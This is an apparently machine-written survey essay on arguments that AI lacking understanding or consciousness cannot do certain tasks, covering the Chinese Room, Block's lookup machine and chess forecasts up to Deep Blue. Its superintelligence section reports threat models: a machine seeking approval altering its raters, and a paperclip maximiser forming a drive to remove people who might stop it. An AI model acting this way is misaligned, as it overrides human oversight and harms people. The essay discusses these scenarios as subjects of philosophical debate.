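# Inferring limits on AI ability from its lack of understanding or consciousness

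## The inference from a missing mind to a missing ability

Critics often argue that because artificial intelligence (AI) does not understand what it is doing, or feels nothing while doing it, there are things it will never be able to do. They used to make this argument about chess programs, objecting that the programs only searched through moves. Now they make it about chatbots, objecting that chatbots only predict the next word.

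The inference is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that nobody could agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A year later the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described similar objections, in which people granted that machines could do many things but added that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He wrote that people usually gave no support for these statements, and he suspected that many of them were the argument from consciousness in disguise.

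Written out, the argument has three lines:

1. The system lacks M (understanding, consciousness or some other feature of a mind).
2. Task T requires M.
3. So the system cannot do T.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the forecast in the third. Most of the debate is about line 1, but line 1 doesn't support the forecast without line 2, which links the missing mind to the missing ability. People often leave line 2 unstated.

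For example, a pocket calculator doesn't understand what a number is, but it multiplies eight-digit numbers correctly. If M is "an understanding of number" and T is "multiplication", then line 1 is true and line 3 is false, so the linking premise must be false. Similarly, a critic could prove that an AI system understands nothing without establishing anything about what it will be able to do next year.

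When a system succeeds at a task that was thought to require understanding or consciousness, either the system had that capacity or the task never required it, and the success alone does not show which. The opposite mistake is to infer a mind from good performance. As Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a system trained to reproduce human behaviour will show the outward signs of a mind whether or not it has one.

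In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2025) presents three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that anything that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person, can think. The second is that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pass the test. The third is that these models are "stochastic parrots", which do not think. Emily Bender and her co-authors coined that phrase in 2021 for a system that stitches word forms together without reference to meaning. Somebody who trusts the test and is sure that the models are parrots must therefore predict that they will fail it, and must give up one of those beliefs if they pass. Rapaport holds that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take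 a model to be intelligent.

### Capability, understanding and experience

The word "understanding" covers several things in these debates, and the argument changes with each of them.

A capability is what a system can reliably do on a stated kind of task, whatever goes on inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. A calculator can multiply, and a tester needs only some multiplication problems and a way of checking the answers to find that out.

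Functional understanding is internal structure that lets a system use information correctly in new situations. A student who has only memorised the answers to last year's exam lacks it. She would get full marks on that paper but couldn't answer the same questions with different numbers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a similar case in a machine, a giant lookup table of addition problems. The table gives the right answer to every sum it contains but has no answer for any other, whereas a program with a general method for adding can handle sums it hasn't been given before.

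Performance can reveal functional understanding if the examiner chooses fresh questions. Turing noted that examiners already do this in oral examinations to discover whether a candidate has really understood something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept answering this well "an easy contrivance".

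Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, meaning there is something it is like to be the system. A person in pain has it whether or not she cries out or moves. Chandaria and colleagues give the extreme case of complete locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is awake and alert but so paralyzed that she cannot voluntarily move even her eyes. She has experience but no means of performing any task, while a calculator performs tasks but, on almost anyone's view, has no experience. As Chandaria and colleagues put it, consciousness is about "being" and intelligence is about "doing", and the two are independent in principle.

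They also distinguish access consciousness, which means that information is available to a system for reasoning, reporting and guiding action. They think AI systems may already have some of it. This report groups access consciousness with functional understanding because it concerns what a system can do with its information, which can be tested, whereas there is no agreed test for felt experience.

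### Language models and benchmarks

Many of the current disputes concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over an enormous body of text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that the result is an approximation to how language continues in a given context, not a table of ready-made replies.

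Developers then train the same weights further, in a stage called post-training. They use examples of instructions with good responses, the preferences of human raters, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs. Some rewards come from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and computer code. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from making models larger.

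A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The leading models score over 90% on one well-known benchmark of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law. These scores measure a capability, but they are evidence of functional understanding only to the extent that the questions are new to the model. If the training data contained the questions, which researchers call contamination, the model could have memorised the answers, like a student who has already seen the exam paper.

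Tests can also miss an ability that a model has, which matters because people often support line 1 by pointing to failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank asked models which was the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and separately compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Some of the failures therefore came from the demand for an explicit verdict, which takes a different skill from keeping track of grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can follow somebody else's false belief. A model fresh from pre-training may be unable to answer in the required format and yet give the right ending the higher probability.

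### What "requires" can mean

The linking premise turns on the word "requires", which people use in at least three senses.

Sometimes T requires M **by definition**. Jefferson asked for a sonnet that came from felt emotion, written by a machine that would also "know that it had written it". A machine without feelings cannot do that, however fine the poem, and no experiment could show otherwise. Enjoying strawberries and cream is similar, since enjoyment includes feeling. On this reading the premise is true, but it leaves open whether the poem will be any good. A lot of argument about AI seems to be of this sort. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, traces disputes over whether current systems "understand" to different assumptions about which criteria understanding has to meet, more than to disagreement about evidence.

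On the **causal necessity** reading, M plays a role in producing T that nothing else could play. The lookup table, for example, has no general method of adding, so it gets sums wrong when they aren't in the table. When M is functional understanding, then, the linking premise is often plausible and the forecast is testable.

The causal reading is much harder to defend when M is felt experience. The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose has tried hardest to defend it. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* (2019), he uses examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is essentially distinct from computation, though still a product of physical laws. Even if he is right, two processes that differ in kind can produce the same results, so a limit on computers follows only if no computation could match what conscious understanding achieves.

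Chandaria and colleagues offer a milder causal account. A generally intelligent system has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, monitor whether its approach is working and change it when it is not. They speculate that conscious awareness may be how organisms do this. Even if they are right, it would not follow that a machine has no other way of doing it, and they see no logical reason why consciousness and intelligence must go together.

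The inference also draws on a **correlation in humans**. Everyone who has multiplied eight-digit numbers on paper was conscious at the time and knew something about numbers. Before calculating machines existed, a person could easily have thought both were required.

The correlation extends beyond humans. Mammals and birds, the animals whose consciousness researchers doubt least, are also among the most flexible in their behaviour, while sponges and nematode worms rank low on both. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, since people credit animals with consciousness partly because they seem clever, although anatomy and responses to anaesthesia provide some independent evidence. Turing attributed the same habit to people's experience of machines. They see thousands of machines in their lives, all built for narrow purposes, and conclude that machines are narrow by nature,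 much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

If only creatures with minds have ever done T, that correlation is some reason to expect T to be hard for anything without a mind. But the reason is weaker for a system that does T in a different way. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) accepts that awareness and intelligence are linked in evolved organisms, but argues that artificial systems could meet all the same cognitive requirements without awareness. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the existing example of a program that solves calculus problems, probably better than most people, though few would call it conscious.

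The inference goes wrong when a speaker shifts from a definition to a causal claim. "You can't really translate a poem without understanding it" sounds undeniable because "really" makes understanding part of what counts as translating. "So its translations will always be bad" is a causal claim about the text the AI produces, which the definition doesn't support.

### "Never", "differently" and "without understanding"

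The conclusion needs as much care as the premises, because people run together three claims that commit them to quite different things.

The strong claim is that the system will *never* do T. Penrose has made forecasts of this type, including in an interview with Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, where he explained why he thought human beings would always be cleverer than computers. Repeated failures cannot prove such a claim, although a single clear success would refute it. A claim about what systems cannot do at a given date is more modest. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not yet do, among them useful household work with robots and writing text free of false statements with very high reliability. The list does not depend on any premise about minds, and its compilers can remove an entry when a system succeeds.

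A weaker claim is that the system does T *differently* from the way people do it, which concedes that it does T. Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of treating any unhuman method as proof that the competence is not genuine "mechanistic chauvinism". The primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial", which *Agentic Large Language Models* borrows for AI, describes a similar habit. A difference in method matters to a forecast if the method fails on some cases, as a lookup table does on any input it doesn't contain. But a general procedure for addition has no such limit, and the fact that no human would think of using it is no reason to expect errors.

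The remaining claim is that the system does T but *does not understand* what it is doing. The philosopher John Searle argued for a claim of this form with his Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. He too accepted that the system does T. If "understand" means functional understanding, the claim gives a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar versions of the task, and a tester can look for them. If it means felt understanding, the claim gives no reason to expect worse answers.

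Turing had already noticed how easily people move between these positions. He wrote that if someone claims a machine can do one of the things it supposedly cannot, and describes a method it could use, the claim will not make much of an impression, because people consider the method, being mechanical, "really rather base". A person can hold that opinion of the method and still accept that the machine does the task.

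## The Chinese Room and what it concedes about behaviour

The Chinese Room is the best-known argument that a computer could do something without understanding what it is doing. The argument assumes that the computer performs its task perfectly, so it doesn't support the conclusion people sometimes draw from it, that computers will fail at tasks that seem to need understanding.

### Following a program by hand

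Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s. The programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't include this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", general information about what happens in restaurants.

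*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguishes two views of such programs. **Weak AI** is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for example because they let psychologists test theories more precisely. **Strong AI** is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program also explains how people understand it. Searle had no objection to weak AI. Neither term, as he used them, describes how capable a system is, so someone who believes only in weak AI can still expect computers to outperform people at everything.

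To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. He sits in a locked room while people outside pass him three things:

1. A batch of Chinese writing.
2. Another batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. A further batch, with English rules that tell him which symbols to pass back out.

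The people outside call these batches "the script", "the story" and "the questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he passes back "the answers". Searle knows none of this. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. To a reader outside, they are as good as his English answers, but he understands only the English. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

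*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, condenses this into two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false.

Searle's explanation is that a program has only syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) and no semantics (what the symbols are about). He concluded only that running a program is not enough for understanding. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and he thought that an artificial device with the same causal powers could understand too.

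Critics most often answer with the "systems reply". They accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

Some philosophers think that memorising the rules might instead create a second mind in the same head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives David Cole's version of this argument. Suppose someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will not describe Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it isn't Searle, so we can't tell from his ignorance whether anyone does. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the answer doesn't affect forecasts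 of ability, because both sides assume the same perfect replies.

### Perfect answers as a premise

Searle's thought experiment supports only line 1 of the previous section's argument, that the system lacks understanding. It cannot also support line 2, that the task requires understanding, because the room gives good answers in Chinese without understanding anything. Anyone who uses the Chinese Room to show that a chatbot understands nothing therefore needs another reason to expect the chatbot to give bad answers.

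The Chinese Room assumes a program that works perfectly, so it doesn't show that anyone can write one. But Searle said outright that a system can have human capacities "in some realm without having any intentionality at all", and gave his desk adding machine as an example. Intentionality is his term for the way beliefs and desires are about things, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather.

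Searle conceded still more in his replies to other critics, where he removed the understanding but left the behaviour as good as before. Some suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle imagined himself in the computer's place, receiving some symbols from the camera and passing out others that moved the legs, without knowing this or understanding anything. Others suggested simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the right Chinese answers came out. He also agreed that if a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be rational to believe that it had a mind until we found out how it worked.

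Searle also said that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched, and asked why a simulation of understanding should be real understanding. This may be a fair question about understanding, but it doesn't apply to ability. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet because the computer doesn't produce water. Computers do produce symbols, so a simulated calculation produces a real sum and a simulated translator produces a real translation.

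### Three predictions found in hindsight

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also concluded that the thought experiment puts no limit on what AI can do. They were looking for claims about AI that events could prove wrong, and they observed that on Searle's view even a computer with all the behaviours of a human being would lack true understanding. They then searched the intuitions around the argument for something testable, while accepting that an author may disagree with predictions that other people extract from his work. They found three:

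- Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people to design better AI.
- Researchers who build AI from logic and hand-written symbols are wrong to credit their programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind, if everything else is equal.

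They judged that the predictions about philosophy and about hand-written symbols had come true, and that it was too early to say whether the one about brain-like components had.

The prediction about symbols has the most substance. In 1980 the dominant approach to AI was what researchers now call "good old-fashioned AI". One such program, SHRDLU, could obey instructions such as "pick up a big red block" in a small simulated world. Armstrong and colleagues read Searle as warning that labelling a symbol "red" or "block" doesn't give a program a grasp of the concept that it could use in a more general environment. This warning concerns functional understanding, and the approach did decline.

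But Armstrong and his co-authors already knew about that decline when they extracted the prediction. Armstrong posted a version of the analysis, *AI prediction case study 3*, on an online forum, where a reader raised the problem of hindsight bias. The reader argued that symbolic AI had failed because of complexity, which Searle had not mentioned. Researchers could not write down all of common knowledge, and the number of possible inferences exploded. Armstrong replied that he had never called these good predictions and had only said "that they were there". He added that Searle had been right to complain about misleading terms.

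The reader's objection seems right. Searle applied his argument to every program, including a simulation of a whole brain. Someone who used it in 1980 to forecast the failure of symbolic AI would have had the same reason to forecast the failure of neural networks running on digital computers, and those networks now hold fluent conversations. The prediction about philosophy is only that progress "may help", and the decline of symbolic AI doesn't show that philosophy helped anyone.

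The prediction about brain-like components does concern ability, but it depends on an assumption that Armstrong and colleagues had to add, that simulating understanding is harder for a system that lacks it. This is a mild form of the linking premise. It may be true, but the Chinese Room does not support it. Nobody has yet tested the prediction, because that would require comparing two equally good teams, one of them building with brain-like parts.

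### From Watson to superintelligence

In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat the best human players at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Searle responded in the Wall Street Journal with a column headed "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", which the blog post *Just FYI* excerpts. He restated the Chinese Room argument and summed up its lesson as "Symbols are not meanings." The headline presupposes that Watson won. Readers could not use the argument to predict which questions Watson would get wrong, or whether a later system would do better.

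Searle went further in October 2014, in a review for The New York Review of Books called "What Your Computer Can't Know". One of the books he reviewed was *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle answered that this was "not a real danger".

*Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (New Savanna, 2017) quotes Searle as saying that when a person adds 2 and 2, the adding is real whether or not anyone is watching, while a pocket calculator only passes through electrical states that people interpret as adding. He made the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He doubted that it had literally played and beaten Kasparov, because a player has to be conscious of playing chess.

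From this he concluded that computers have no beliefs, desires or motivation of their own, so a superintelligent computer could not really be malicious and would not set out to destroy us. Yet in the same review he conceded that "for many purposes" the right behaviour is enough, and asked who would care whether a computer that could fly airplanes or win at chess was conscious. He also found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill everyone they saw.

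The last step is mistaken. If malice includes a felt motive, then a machine without feelings cannot be malicious, by definition. But whether a machine will do things that kill people depends on its behaviour, and Searle had argued since 1980 that any behaviour could occur without a mind. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger lies in what the machine does. Google had to work hard to make self-driving cars safe, even though the cars feel nothing. Hibbard also described ways a more powerful system could go wrong without malice. For instance, a machine that acts to gain approval might alter the people who give that approval.

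Olle Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* accepts the Chinese Room for the sake of argument and shows that Searle's conclusion still doesn't follow. Häggström's example is a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to give a high value to having both rooks on the c-file when the pawns stand in a certain way, and then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. If the program has no real desires, we can call this a "z-desire" (z for "zombie"), but the rooks still end up on the c-file. In the same way, a machine programmed to make as many paperclips as possible could form a z-desire to remove the people who might stop it. The example shows only that a machine's lack of real desires doesn't make it safe, not that anyone is likely to build such a machine.

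Bostrom had not assumed that the machine would have a mind in Searle's sense. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that he leaves open in his book whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and that he calls "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns in a footnote. Bostrom worried about a system that plans very well but has a badly chosen goal. MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives Knight Capital as an example of harm without malice. The trading firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code in its trading algorithms.

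Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, objected from a different position in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but argued that ordinary technologies "outperform us in ever more tasks", largely because people have made the world easier for them to work in. He thus rejects the inference from a lack of understanding to a limit on ability. His explanation suggests instead that machines will do worse in places that nobody has adapted to them, which can be tested without taking any view about minds. Searle's published reply addressed Floridi's theory of information but not this point.

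Searle ended his review by comparing an artificial brain to an artificial heart. Unlike a computer model of a heart, an artificial heart pumps blood, because it duplicates the causal power of a real one. It doesn't need to be made of muscle. Ned O'Gorman (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) pointed out that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does, and asked whether it could skip a beat "in a moment of terror or wonder". A patient can live without that as long as the heart pumps. Likewise, a chess computer is hard to beat because it finds good moves, however else it differs from a human player.

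Part of Searle's case survives these replies. Good answers don't prove that a system has any felt understanding, and if a machine has no experience, words such as "malice" and "resentment" don't literally apply to it. That affects how we should treat the machine and whom we should blame when it does harm, but it gives us no reason to expect the machine to be harmless or incompetent.

### A machine that looks up every reply

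Searle didn't specify what was in his rulebook, but Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a conversational machine whose workings are completely clear. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

Block asks us to consider every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out the ones in which everything one party says is sensible, and stores them. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write them as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine looks for conversations that start with A, B and C. This continues for the hour.

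The addition table in the previous section failed on any sum it didn't contain. Block's machine never fails this way, because its store covers everything the judge could type. Even so, he says, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until you learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead.

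Nobody could build the machine, however. Take an exchange of only 100 words, with a vocabulary of 20,000. There are 20,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible exchanges is

20,000^100 = 2^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^430.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store one exchange, the machine would need about 10^350 universes.

Block's design can be made smaller, but not small enough to build. He describes a version that stores a single reply to each remark, so the number of cases depends only on what the judge types. If the judge types half of the 100 words, there are still about 10^215 cases. The programmers cannot leave out nonsensical remarks, because the judge may type nonsense and the machine must respond sensibly to it. People can also type far more than 100 words in an hour. None of this damages Block's argument about the concept of intelligence,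 which requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

If a real system gives good answers to a wide range of questions that its makers could not have foreseen, it cannot be finding all of them in a lookup table. It must be computing at least some of them, using a procedure far smaller than the list of cases the procedure covers. To be that small, the procedure has to exploit regularities in language or in the subject. Good performance on new questions is therefore some evidence of functional understanding.

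The strength of this evidence depends on the questions. Block describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for words such as "father" or "everybody" and gave a stock response to the highest-ranking one it found. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. The program was only about two hundred lines long, but Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. It rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. A short, friendly chat is therefore weak evidence about how a system works, while long and varied questioning by someone looking for tricks is much stronger.

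Showing that a program computes its answers, rather than looking them up in a table, is not evidence that it feels anything, though. It might feel no more than a table does, depending on which theory of consciousness is true.

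## Chess and the dismissal of brute-force search

Chess was one of the first problems AI researchers worked on, and many people believed that playing it well required thought. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on brute-force search, which chooses a move by examining very large numbers of possible continuations. Some people had predicted that this would never be enough. Others said afterwards that the victory didn't count, because the machine had only searched.

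### How a program chooses a move

A chess program works out the legal moves in the current position, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. Programmers call these branching continuations the **game tree**. No computer can follow every branch to the end of the game, because a complete chess tree has something like 10^120 paths.

The program therefore stops after a certain number of moves and uses a formula, the **evaluation function**, to score each position it has reached. The formula might subtract a lot for a lost queen and a little for a bishop stuck behind its own pawns. A high score means the position looks good for the program.

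The program then works backwards from the scores using a rule called **minimax**, which assumes that the program will always pick the highest score available and the opponent will always pick the lowest. Suppose the program is choosing between moves A and B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to scores of 3 and 5. The opponent will choose the 3, so A is worth 3. After B, the replies lead to scores of 1 and 9. The opponent will choose the 1, so B is worth 1, and the program plays A.

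**Alpha-beta pruning** gives the same answer with less work. Once the program has calculated that A is worth 3 and found the reply to B that scores 1, it can drop B without checking the other reply. That reply might lower B's value further, but it can't raise it, because the opponent can always choose the 1.

This saves an enormous amount of work. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means scoring

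35^8 ≈ 2 × 10^12 positions.

If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning cuts this to about

2 × 35^4 ≈ 3 million positions.

Programs can't determine the best move order in advance, but good ones estimate it well enough to come close to ideal pruning. At Deep Blue's speed of about 200 million positions a second, the full search would take three hours and the ideally pruned search less than a fiftieth of a second.

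### Forecasts in both directions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They made the prediction in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a speech that Simon gave that November. They also expected a computer to prove an important new mathematical theorem and to write music that critics valued. They said that "machines that think, that learn, and that create" already existed and would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

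Their evidence was thin, as they partly admitted. Their program found proofs in logic, but they said successful programs of this type were "still very few". The existing chess programs handled only the rudiments of the game. The chess forecast came true thirty years late. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) suggests that people at the front of a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate its difficulties.

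The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He reported that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program written by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw.

Dreyfus quoted a chess player who began his analysis by saying that he noticed an undefended rook. According to Dreyfus, the player "zeroed in" on the rook without checking every piece in turn, because cues from all over the board, at the fringes of his consciousness, made that area look interesting. Only then did he start "counting out", or working through moves and replies one by one. Dreyfus argued that a computer can only count out, and that the number of continuations in chess grows too fast for that to be enough.

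Dreyfus inferred a limit on computers' abilities from their lack of "fringe consciousness". But he didn't say that they would never play good chess. He wrote that for finite games with exact rules, such as chess, the objection was only practical, since a computer could in principle calculate everything. He also thought that a human player who could have a machine count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent". Yet he listed chess among the activities in which "significant developments" would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and he concluded that "the boundary is near".

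In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had arranged the game. Papert's openly hostile reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), recounts that a newsletter printed the moves with Dreyfus's line about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

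Dreyfus was right about that sentence. But he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near, and Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was a "significant development". If it was, Dreyfus had misjudged where the boundary lay. If it wasn't, the boundary could be beyond the level most human players ever reach, so researchers who hoped to match ordinary human ability were not deluding themselves.

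Papert also complained that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers. He wrote that even if a task was beyond the machines of the 1960s, one could still ask about a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity. In chess, searching one move further ahead multiplies the work by 35, or by about 6 with ideal pruning. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look about two moves further ahead without pruning and about four with it. A millionfold increase doubles those gains.

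Dreyfus was therefore right that the growth of the search tree was a serious obstacle and that a computer was unlikely to be champion by 1967. He also noticed that programs that didn't imitate human shortcuts had done at least as well as those that did, which fits what happened later. But he mistakenly treated the way people avoid the obstacle as the only way past it. Papert objected that our impression of how our own minds work doesn't tell us how a machine must work to get the same result.

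The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder forecast in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". Programs might one day beat everyone at chess, he wrote, but they would not be only chess players. They would be "programs of general intelligence", and as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a task and look at it as a whole, and that a program with this ability would not be limited to chess. He labelled his answer a speculation, but it was clear enough to be tested, and events proved it wrong.

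### The match of 1997

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. The IBM team then redesigned some of the hardware and doubled the machine's speed. Deep Blue won the rematch, which ended on 11 May 1997, 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Deep Blue consisted of about thirty linked computers, each with 16 extra processors. It could examine 200 million positions a second, compared with perhaps three for Kasparov. Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) calculates that Deep Blue could therefore examine 36 billion positions in the three minutes available for an average move. By the arithmetic above, that is enough to look almost seven moves ahead without pruning and about thirteen with ideal pruning.

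A deep search is of little use if the program scores the final positions badly. People had to decide what the evaluation function should reward, and the IBM team consulted grandmasters. The team also gave Deep Blue an opening book, a stored table of moves for the start of the game. In the deciding sixth game, Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order, and Deep Blue had the right reply in its book. In addition to speed, Deep Blue therefore depended on a good deal of human chess knowledge, which the phrase "brute force" tends to obscure.

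Deep Blue could use this knowledge only to choose moves, though. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing between the two matches, noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". It couldn't answer elementary questions such as "What is checkmate?" or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.) Deep Blue would never have moved a bishop to a square of the wrong colour, but it couldn't state the general rule.

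The second game of the rematch tested a narrower version of the linking premise. Experts thought calculation was enough for tactics, where the pieces are attacking one another and a player can work out who comes out ahead, but that strategy needed a feel for the position. Earlier computers had tended to play aimlessly when there was nothing definite to calculate. Kasparov steered the game into a blocked position with few tactical chances, and Deep Blue still won. According to the Washington Examiner essay, grandmasters watching the game said they would have taken the machine for one of the great human players. Kasparov was so surprised that he hinted at human interference, but the essay found no evidence of it.

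One game can't show that computers had mastered strategy, and six are too few to establish which player was stronger. Later results removed the doubt about the match as a whole. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program on sale to the public, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik without losing a game. A chess writer in Standpoint, who had once agreed that no computer would ever be stronger than the best human player, recalled that the program never looked like losing one.

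### "It only calculates"

On its website for the matches, IBM posed the question "Does Deep Blue use artificial intelligence?" and answered no. Korf criticised this answer in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* before the rematch, so it was not a reaction to Deep Blue's victory. During the rematch, Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way," and explained that it played by sheer speed of calculation.

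Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, observed that IBM's answer seemed to equate AI with imitating human thought. By that definition the answer was correct, because no person examines 200 million positions a second. But AI researchers had never limited themselves to imitating people. In the 1950s they had added evaluation functions and alpha-beta pruning to minimax, largely to play chess, and Korf argued that if any technique deserved the name AI, this combination did. He suspected that IBM avoided the term because the field had a poor reputation, partly because its researchers had promised a chess champion within ten years and failed to deliver one. IBM and Korf agreed about how Deep Blue worked and how well it played, and disagreed only about whether to call it AI.

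Other commentators said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly", without understanding the position. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, replied a few days after the match in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). He began by admitting that he had been wrong too, because a year earlier he had told his students that computers would not challenge the best players for many years.

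McDermott replied that any explanation of intelligence would have to refer to smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Each neuron in a grandmaster's brain carries out tiny operations that involve no understanding of chess. So the fact that the individual steps are unintelligent can't show that the whole process is, or people would count as unintelligent too.

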